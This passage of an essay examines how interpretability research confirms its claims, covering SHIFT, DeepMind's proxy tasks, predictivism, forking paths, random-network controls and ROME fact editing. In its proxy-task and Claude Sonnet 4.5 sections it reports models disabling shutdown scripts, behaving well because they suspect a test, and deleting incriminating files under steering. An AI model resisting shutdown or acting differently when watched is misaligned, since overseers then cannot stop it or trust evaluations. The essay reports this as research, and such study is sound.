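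According to a reply to Hua's post, the experiment showed that SHIFT works as intended, because ablating the features stopped the classifier from relearning gender, but it did not show that SHIFT beats simpler methods. SHIFT may still have one advantage, since it can reveal a misleading cue that nobody has noticed, while a person has to know about the cue to delete the words that carry it.

Other researchers have built on the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automated measure of SAE quality. They also used Amazon reviews, a dataset that was suggested in the reply to Hua as a better one for comparing SHIFT with word deletion. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that roughly matches SHIFT on the biographies while using fewer features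 and less computing time. The method is therefore more efficient, but matching SHIFT on these biographies doesn't show a deeper understanding of the model.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned similar ideas into a research programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now starts projects from a "North Star", a goal that would help make very capable future AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study those future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task they can attempt and measure on a current model. Success at a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star. The team says its proxy tasks are very similar to Marks's downstream tasks, but it adds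 the North Star because a task can confirm that an insight is true without showing that it is important.

The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 it had tried to make SAEs reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features. These measures improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error meant, or how low it had to be. It learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were mixed.

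The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They stopped there, without examining any activations. (Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

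For more open-ended projects, the team recommends following one's curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then finding a task that tests the findings. It advises against stating the result purely in interpretability terms. In the team's view, finding that a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail is stronger evidence than finding that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems to represent awareness of tests.

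The researcher doesn't have to choose this task in advance. "It's fine if the proxy task is post-hoc fit to your insights", the team writes. Curiosity often leads to discoveries that nobody could have planned a task for, and the task is meant to filter out ideas that don't enable anything. If researchers can't find a suitable task after a genuine effort, the team considers this a bad sign and advises them to move on.

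In one of the team's examples, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. The base model could continue quite well from "Wait" when given the word, which suggested that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

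Venhoff and Arcuschin chose the task after forming their hypothesis, but before they knew whether the hybrid would work. The hybrid could have failed, so its success is evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence would be much weaker if a team tried ten tasks and reported only the one that worked, just as a search over 32 layers is weak evidence for the layer it finds. The rule that researchers may choose the task after the hypothesis allows both practices, and readers can tell them apart only if researchers report the tasks that failed.

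When a project aims to understand something, the team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as its proxy task, including a prediction about an intervention. An earlier paper by members of the team claimed that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If so, ablating this direction should make the model comply, and testing that prediction counts as a proxy task. The team considers comparisons with rival methods less important for this kind of work than for work that proposes a new method.

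This brings the programme close to the view that causal tests are enough, since a successful prediction about an intervention counts under both. But the team wants the prediction to be about behaviour that matters for the North Star, and it would judge even full reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. In 2026, Anthropic used similar predictions to compare interpretability tools. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edits the prompts and records what changes. An AI agent using a tool then judges whether a given edit changes the behaviour. The pipeline also writes often compelling explanations of the behaviour, but Anthropic uses only the measured outcomes as the right answers.

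Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy might differ from the real goal, to test on different data, and to change the proxy when it stops tracking that goal.

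Researchers disagree about which proxies are safest in this respect. The team is wary of exploring model organisms (models deliberately trained to have some trait) because their oddities may not carry over to other models. A commenter argued in *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* that artificial cases may be the better guide to future systems. For example, forcing the first words of an answer can make today's models reveal secrets, but smarter models may learn to detect this, and researchers could train a model to do so now. In the exchange that followed, both sides accepted model organisms for testing a narrow, expected problem and preferred ordinary models for open-ended exploration.

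Another critic objected to emphasizing planned benefits at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow pure curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

### Exploring first, testing at the end

Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, relies more on curiosity. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries many things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check, but not very helpful for guiding the search.

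Researchers on one project began by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and explored for a month or two without a definite goal. They then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the Assistant, which led them to ask whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to trick into misbehaving. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had needed a task from the start. The team attributes the group's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to find, and expects most researchers to need stricter limits.

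Lindsey's approach also gives a reason to keep the task out of the search. If researchers suppress a model's awareness of tests to see how it really behaves, they can legitimately adjust the method until the awareness disappears, but not until the model misbehaves, because they want to measure how often it misbehaves.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

That example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic tested the model on 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned actions, but more than 80 per cent of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test. It may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

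To find out, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Four were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", that had become more active on such tests during training. They found six more SAE features by less systematic methods, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. The other four directions came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every token position.

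All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of the honeypots, though most of the 14 led to none or to a rate between 1 and 5 per cent. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length as those for the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the length of the vectors alone does not explain the effect. The control matches the ten chosen SAE features more closely than the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied.

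The researchers controlled the strength of the steering less carefully, adjusting it ad hoc to get the largest observable effects without making the model incoherent. If those effects included misaligned actions, the adjustment would have raised the rate that the steering was meant to reveal. The random features make it unlikely that this explains the whole result, but it could have made the figure of 8 to 9 per cent too high.

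The effect also varied between tests. Steering raised misaligned actions from none to one or a few on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. In longer conversations with an AI auditor, some of the directions increased concerning behaviour much more than random directions did. Without steering, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted slightly better than chance whether an earlier version of the model would misbehave, which suggests that these features play a small part in its normal behaviour.

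Google DeepMind presents the case as a success for its programme because interpretability researchers used a simple vector and an incomplete understanding of the model to repair a safety test that had stopped working. Anthropic draws the milder conclusion that the model's good behaviour depended partly on awareness of the test. It adds that even under the most effective steering, the model behaved badly less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which did so roughly 11 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic points out that the model need not have had such a strategy, since noticing a test might simply remind it of its principles.

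The steering was useful as a tool because it produced behaviour that the auditors had not seen in the unsteered model, and strengthened the case for more realistic tests. The theory behind it, that these directions represent awareness of tests and that this awareness holds back misconduct, is less certain. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would have directly made the model less ethical. It considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features seem to refer to good or bad conduct. In one case where steering led the model to delete incriminating files, the researchers suggest that it may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

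This uncertainty also makes it unclear whether the tool works. With SHIFT, the balanced biographies showed whether the classifier worked, regardless of why. Nobody has comparable data on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it believes a situation is real. If the directions did mix awareness with ethics, the steering caused the misaligned actions, and the repaired test was measuring the wrong thing. So a practical success can replace an explanation only when the success can be checked independently.

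*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.5, steering again reduced mentions of tests but had little effect on misalignment. Hua guesses that changes in training had made the new model rely less on the thought of being in a test as a reminder to behave well. The steering may also have been too weak. Anthropic applied it only at the middle layer, and it did not stop the mentions entirely. Hua suggests steering at several layers until they disappear. A commenter doubted that this would be a conclusive test, because the model might stop mentioning its suspicions and still act on them.

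## The view that predictions must be fixed before the data are seen

Anthropic's researchers tuned the strength of their steering by its effects, so nobody can tell from the final figures how much smaller those effects would have been at a strength chosen beforehand. On a third view of confirmation, a result supports a claim only if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. That depends on when the researchers made such choices and which rival explanations they ruled out.

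### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued about a version of this view for centuries. They call a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was proposed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism holds that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a dispute between William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes should impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later tried to explain why predictions seem to support a theory more than they do. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and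 that this reason, rather than the timing, strengthens the hypothesis.

Data can support a theory even if they were known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers knew before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way they could not explain. General relativity explained the shift, and scientists counted this as strong support. A common explanation, as Choi notes in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, is that Einstein had not used the shift to build the theory. Philosophers call such a fact use-novel.

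Use-novelty is a weaker requirement than prediction in the everyday sense, and it suits a field in which many people study the same few open models. A result published two years ago can test a new claim if the claim's author did not rely on it. But a team that picks layer 12 because ablation did the most damage there has already used that result and can't count it again as support.

Ronald Giere made this into a strict rule. Giere argued that facts used to form a hypothesis give no evidence for it, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". The rule is too strict. Suppose someone draws thousands of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30 per cent are black. The hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black is based entirely on the draws, yet the draws support it very well.

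### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives a similar example. If a teacher computes the average test score of a class, the hypothesis "the average is x" will fit the scores whatever they are, but it would not fit them if it were false. Mayo thinks Giere confuses a fit that is certain whatever the data are with a fit that is certain whether or not the hypothesis is true, when only the second is worthless as evidence.

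Mayo's own requirement is severity. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo writes that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false or flawed if it were. Mayo adds in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if it survives because nobody did much to refute it.

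The severity of a test depends on the whole procedure, including any search. In the sentiment example, a false claim about a layer named in advance has a 95 per cent chance of failing the test, but a search through 32 layers that play no role in sentiment has only a 19 per cent chance of finding no layer that passes. The search is therefore a poor test even if the measurements at layer 12 are the same.

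The search does establish that ablating layer 12 did more damage on these 1,000 reviews than ablating any other layer. The team can read this off the data, just as one can with the class average. The claim that layer 12 is where the model handles sentiment goes further, because it also covers other reviews and the cause of the damage, and the search tests it only weakly. Mayo draws a similar line in discussing a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so Mayo rejects hypotheses that researchers form by picking out those correlations. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober have objected that Mayo measures severity differently here than for the class average. Mayo replies that the two versions express the same idea.

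A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why an advance prediction can still be informative. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the random-looking results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Although the two lists are identical, most people would trust the second person's prediction for the 100th toss much more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

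Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The person who merely watched them then seems about as likely to be right about the next toss as the person who predicted them. The pattern itself now gives a reason to expect the last result, so it matters much less whether someone wrote the sequence down before or after the tosses.

Examples like these have led most philosophers to a weak form of predictivism, on which prediction is better only because it is a sign of something else. Maher takes it as a sign of a reliable method, and Mayo takes it as a sign of a severe test. Hitchcock and Sober emphasize overfitting, because someone who adjusts a theory to fit the data may also fit the noise in them. Choi argues that all these accounts give a reason to preregister, because a dated plan lets others check whether the method, the test or the fit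 was as good as it looks.

### HARKing and forking paths

Suppose the sentiment team sweeps all 32 layers and finds the largest effect at layer 12. The team then writes in its paper's introduction that it had expected layer 12 to matter, because middle layers combine words into meanings. Kerr, in *HARKing* (1998), named this practice "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had been held beforehand. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about novel prediction, considers a scientist who lies in this way and notes that the lie seems to undermine the scientist's results. That reaction is hard to justify unless fitting a hypothesis to known results (accommodation) supports it less than predicting them does.

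Most researchers don't lie about their hypotheses, and many never run a search. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that their results can be misleading anyway. They distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis on data y, where φ stands for all the choices about what to measure, include and compare:

1. T(y): run a single standard test, with no choices to make.
2. T(y; φ): make the choices before seeing the data.
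3. T(y; φ(y)): look at the data, then run the one test that seems sensible.
4. T(y; φ_best(y)): run many tests and report the best.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers often run only one test but let the data guide which one, so they would have run a different test on different data. When critics point this out, the researchers think they are being accused of running many tests and hiding the failures. They answer truthfully that they ran only one, but this doesn't address the criticism.

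One of their examples is a 2013 study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colours, but a difference in pink alone would also have fit their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each of these choices looks reasonable to someone who has seen the data, and together they give researchers many ways to find support for the theory.

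The p-value, the usual statistical measure of surprise, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Gelman explains in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that computing a valid p-value requires knowing which analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different.

An interpretability team can easily take such a path. For example, it might erase sentiment at layer 12, see the logit difference fall, and stop. If the logit difference had barely moved, the team might have noticed a clear drop in the right word's probability and reasonably argued that probability is what users experience. Or it might have found the effect only in long reviews, where the model has more information to track. The team ran one test and reported it honestly, but several other outcomes would have led to the same conclusion.

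Gelman and Loken recommend following an exploratory study with a second one that has a fixed plan and new data. They describe how Brian Nosek and colleagues found a strong relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task, then repeated the study before publishing it. The repetition had more than a 99 per cent chance of success if the first estimate was right, but it found no significant relationship (p = 0.59).

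They admit that they can rarely do this, since nobody can collect a new set of wars or financial crises. Interpretability researchers have less excuse for not doing it, because they can usually write new prompts and run the same model again.

### Whether the date of a theory matters

The opposing argument is that evidence bears on a theory in the same way no matter when someone wrote the theory down. Alan Musgrave imagined two scientists who propose the same theory, only one of whom used a certain set of data to build it. If data can't confirm a theory they were used to build, then these data confirm the theory for the second scientist but not for the first, which seems absurd. Jarrett Leplin complained that theorists' hopes and intentions don't seem relevant to whether their theories are true.

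*The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2019) applies this argument to research practice. Rubin imagines a researcher who gives some students an apple every day for a week, measures various outcomes, and finds that their mood improved. The researcher then searches the literature, learns that vitamin C is supposed to improve mood and that apples contain it, and presents "eating apples improves mood" as the hypothesis. Readers can judge how plausible the hypothesis is from the earlier work alone and then take the new result into account. They don't count any evidence twice, even if the paper misleads them about when the researcher thought of the hypothesis.

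This is right about an ideal reader, but measuring "a variety of outcomes" makes a chance finding more likely. If the researcher measured ten independent outcomes and apples do nothing, the chance that at least one appears to improve at the 5 per cent significance level is about 40 per cent. Had sleep improved instead of mood, the researcher would have looked for a theory about apples and sleep, and might well have found one. Readers see only the theory the researcher found, so they can't easily tell how strongly earlier work favoured mood over the other nine outcomes.

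Rubin's defence therefore works best where established theory allows few hypotheses. John Worrall, who denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that time order matters, asks whether a theory *needed* the data to fix some part of it. General relativity explains Mercury's orbit, which was already known, without having needed it for this purpose. Worrall contrasts this with Philip Gosse's suggestion that God created the Earth recently, complete with ancient-looking fossils. A creationist can use the fossils to choose a version of creationism, but they give nobody else a reason to become a creationist. Choi accepts Worrall's test but points out that it is hard to apply in young sciences, where a compelling theoretical reason can be found for almost any choice. Interpretability is young in this sense, because no established theory predicts which of 32 layers should handle sentiment.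 A competent researcher could defend an early layer because it holds the words, a middle one because it holds their meanings, or a late one because it holds the answer.

Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage, because people who are only looking for a hypothesis have less motive to tamper with the data than people who have staked a prediction on them. Choi replies that preregistration also limits tampering, since it commits researchers to their sampling and analysis. This works only if they stick to the plan.

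### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), they asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) notes that a typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so at least one false positive is almost certain. Even if each voxel had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely appearing active, about 130 would. *Trawling the brain* (Science News) reports that the active regions disappeared when the team reanalysed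 the scan with a correction for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. In place of the fish, it uses a network with random weights, which therefore contains no relevant mechanism. If a method finds an explanation in that network, similar findings in a trained network need stronger justification.

To produce a simple example, the researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main directions in which these averages varied. They then checked whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with whether it was positive or negative. Several combinations of layer and direction passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers deliberately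 did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. But a simple probe also classified sentences it had not trained on with better than trivial accuracy, and correcting for multiple tests is not meant to remove that result.

More established methods have failed in similar ways. Adebayo and colleagues reported the problem with saliency maps and random weights in 2018. Other researchers have changed the maps at will with small changes to images that left the network's predictions the same. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and recovered features that seemed interpretable. Sensible-looking SAE features are therefore weak evidence about what a model learned in training, unless they are clearly better than those from an untrained copy.

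*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that can lie behind such results:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
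- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, someone shows that a probe can read a concept and claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many of the mismatches. The researchers consider non-identifiability the most fundamental problem.

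### Random networks as controls

Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then its average score over those questions:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

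where q is a question and D measures how far apart the two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this pattern. The questions are about what the network will output after a swap, D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the accuracy is 1 − L(e). Researchers usually report this accuracy as a single number, although they measure it on a limited sample. If an explanation is right on 70 of 100 pairs, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent.

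The explanation should also beat the same method applied to random networks. The researchers run the method on B networks with the same architecture and randomized weights, count how many score at least as well as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test needn't take much compute. For a large model, randomizing only part of it or shuffling the labels is a control that takes less compute.

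They tried this on three kinds of probe. For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 sentences at every layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomized copies. Probes at every layer of the real model did far better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

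The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the control kept the model's learned token vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the vectors passed through the random layers. The probe did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. So this model's layers add something to its representation of geography, but much of what a probe finds in them was already in the token vectors.

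Comparing a layer with a random network measures how much the layers' training added, which is closer to what most claims about mechanisms concern than whether the information is present. A layer that fails to beat the random network may still contain the information, because the words of a review carry sentiment and random layers pass some of it on. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomizing everything except the token vectors tests whether training the later layers did.

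### Explanations that fit equally well

A toy network from the same work shows why random controls aren't enough. The network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

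Further interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. If the circuit contained only B, changing A would have no effect and the output would stay at 0, so this result rules out that circuit. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both parts. In a large network, where backup pathways may work only in certain contexts, researchers don't know in advance which intervention would distinguish the candidates.

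Fixing the prediction beforehand would not have helped here. A researcher could register the prediction that A alone will reproduce the network's answers, test it once on new inputs and get a perfect score. But the prediction also holds if the network uses both parts, as this one does, so the score would not show that the network uses only A. The same prediction about B would get a perfect score too. Fixing a prediction beforehand protects against luck and flexible choices, but to rule out a rival explanation that makes the same prediction, the researcher has to find an experiment where the two explanations predict different results.

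### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on, which they call identification assumptions. When patching a component changes a model's behaviour, for instance, the usual conclusion holds only if the patch did not work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues have shown that patching can work this way. Claims about SAE features often depend on the features being the model's own basic units, but Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

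Lin and Liu first audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of their assumptions and four stated none. Seven did not try to test whether their claim might be false, and the other three did so only partly. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. The remaining two, which distinguished the score from the causal claim, were both critiques of existing methods.

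The audit can't show how common these habits are in the field, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately instead of at random and a single person classified them. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would be unlikely to mention such a section even if the paper had one. Their agreement was also weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made this substitution.

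The low agreement could mean that papers state their assumptions unclearly, as Lin and Liu think, but it could just as well mean that the categories were unclear. Their full-text sample of ten is better evidence, and it suggests that readers have to work out the assumptions even in prominent papers.

They want authors who make a causal claim to list its assumptions, explain why each is plausible, and either test each one or state what finding would count against it. Authors could do all this after seeing their results, and it would still make the claim easier to refute, because readers would know where to look for a rival explanation.

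### Choosing a task after the insight

Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme allows researchers to choose a task after having an insight. This may conflict with fixing predictions in advance, depending on what the researchers know when they choose.

Suppose a team explores a model, forms a hypothesis, and only then thinks of a task on which the hypothesis would make a difference. It decides how to measure success, then runs the test once on fresh data. The result is use-novel because it played no part in forming the hypothesis or choosing the task, and the hypothesis could have failed the test. Predictivists have no reason to object, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its requirements.

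Now suppose the team tries its method on ten independent tasks and reports only the one that worked. Suppose also that a worthless method has a 5 per cent chance of beating the baseline on each task, and a good one has a 60 per cent chance. A win on a single task chosen beforehand is 12 times as likely with a good method as with a worthless one. At least one win in ten is nearly certain with a good method but has a 40 per cent chance with a worthless one, so it is only about 2.5 times as likely with a good method. If readers learned that the method had won on exactly one of the ten tasks, they should conclude that it is probably worthless, because that result is about 200 times as likely with a worthless method.

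Some cases fall between these two because of forking paths. A team may run a quick pilot, see which task looks promising and develop only that one. Or it may choose a task in good faith, get a poor result, and then decide that the task didn't suit the insight. Google DeepMind advises researchers to move on if they can't find a suitable task after a genuine effort, but a genuine effort could mean two tasks or twenty. A dated list of the tasks a team attempted, with the result of each, would remove most of this ambiguity without requiring teams to choose a task before exploring.

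The two views therefore differ less on timing than they seem to. Pragmatists can accept requirements to run a fresh test and report every attempt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that explanations should be useful, but warns that a practical benchmark without a proper control can produce false findings too. The two views do differ on importance. Pragmatists will still question whether a prediction about a quirk of GPT-2 matters, even if it passes a very severe test.

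Pragmatists can also argue that some successes are too large to be luck. If a worthless method had a one in a million chance of solving a problem, its chance of solving at least one of ten such problems would still be only about one in 100,000. Gelman and Loken agree that flexible choices do little harm when effects are large and measurements precise. But ruling out luck leaves other explanations. SHIFT did very well on the biographies and would very likely have passed a preregistered test too. People came to think its success showed less about SAEs because Hua got similar results by deleting pronouns and titles.

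## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME, the method for editing single facts, has a history similar to SHIFT's. In 2022, researchers traced facts to a model's middle layers and edited those layers. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the prediction that locating a fact shows where to edit it. A year later, another team tested that prediction one fact at a time and found that it failed, although the edits still worked.

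### Causal Tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, Causal Tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. **Clean run:** give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. It answers "Seattle".
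2. **Noised run:** add random noise to the token vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run:** repeat the noised run, but put back the saved activation at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect of that activation is the amount by which it raises the probability of the right answer:

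tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

The team averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at that token regained at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

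### How ROME changes a fact

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key is the pattern of neuron activity that identifies the subject, and the value contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*, by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of texts that end with the name.
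2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, while changing as little as possible how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with a matrix W′ that turns k\* into v\*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as required. C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including it in the formula keeps the disturbance to other memories as small as possible. The change is called rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

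ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100.0 per cent of edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing.

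The team also tried ROME at different layers and token positions. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalized best at layer 18, within the band of middle layers where tracing effects were large. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. Their later paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), introduced MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, which the team again chose from averaged tracing results.

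### Checking one fact at a time

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results for individual facts often differ from the average. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9. But many facts had their largest tracing effects outside those layers, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with large tracing effects there than for facts without them.

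To test this, the team took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They expressed each tracing effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 43 per cent. They restored MLP outputs in groups of five neighbouring layers and, for each layer, used the token with the largest effect.

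They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

A score of 1 means the edit raised the new answer's probability as far as possible. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was −0.13, so edits worked slightly *worse* for facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

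The team also used regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Meng and colleagues had compared averages across layers, and averages can agree even when there is no relation for individual facts. Here is an invented example with four facts and two layers:

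| Fact | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
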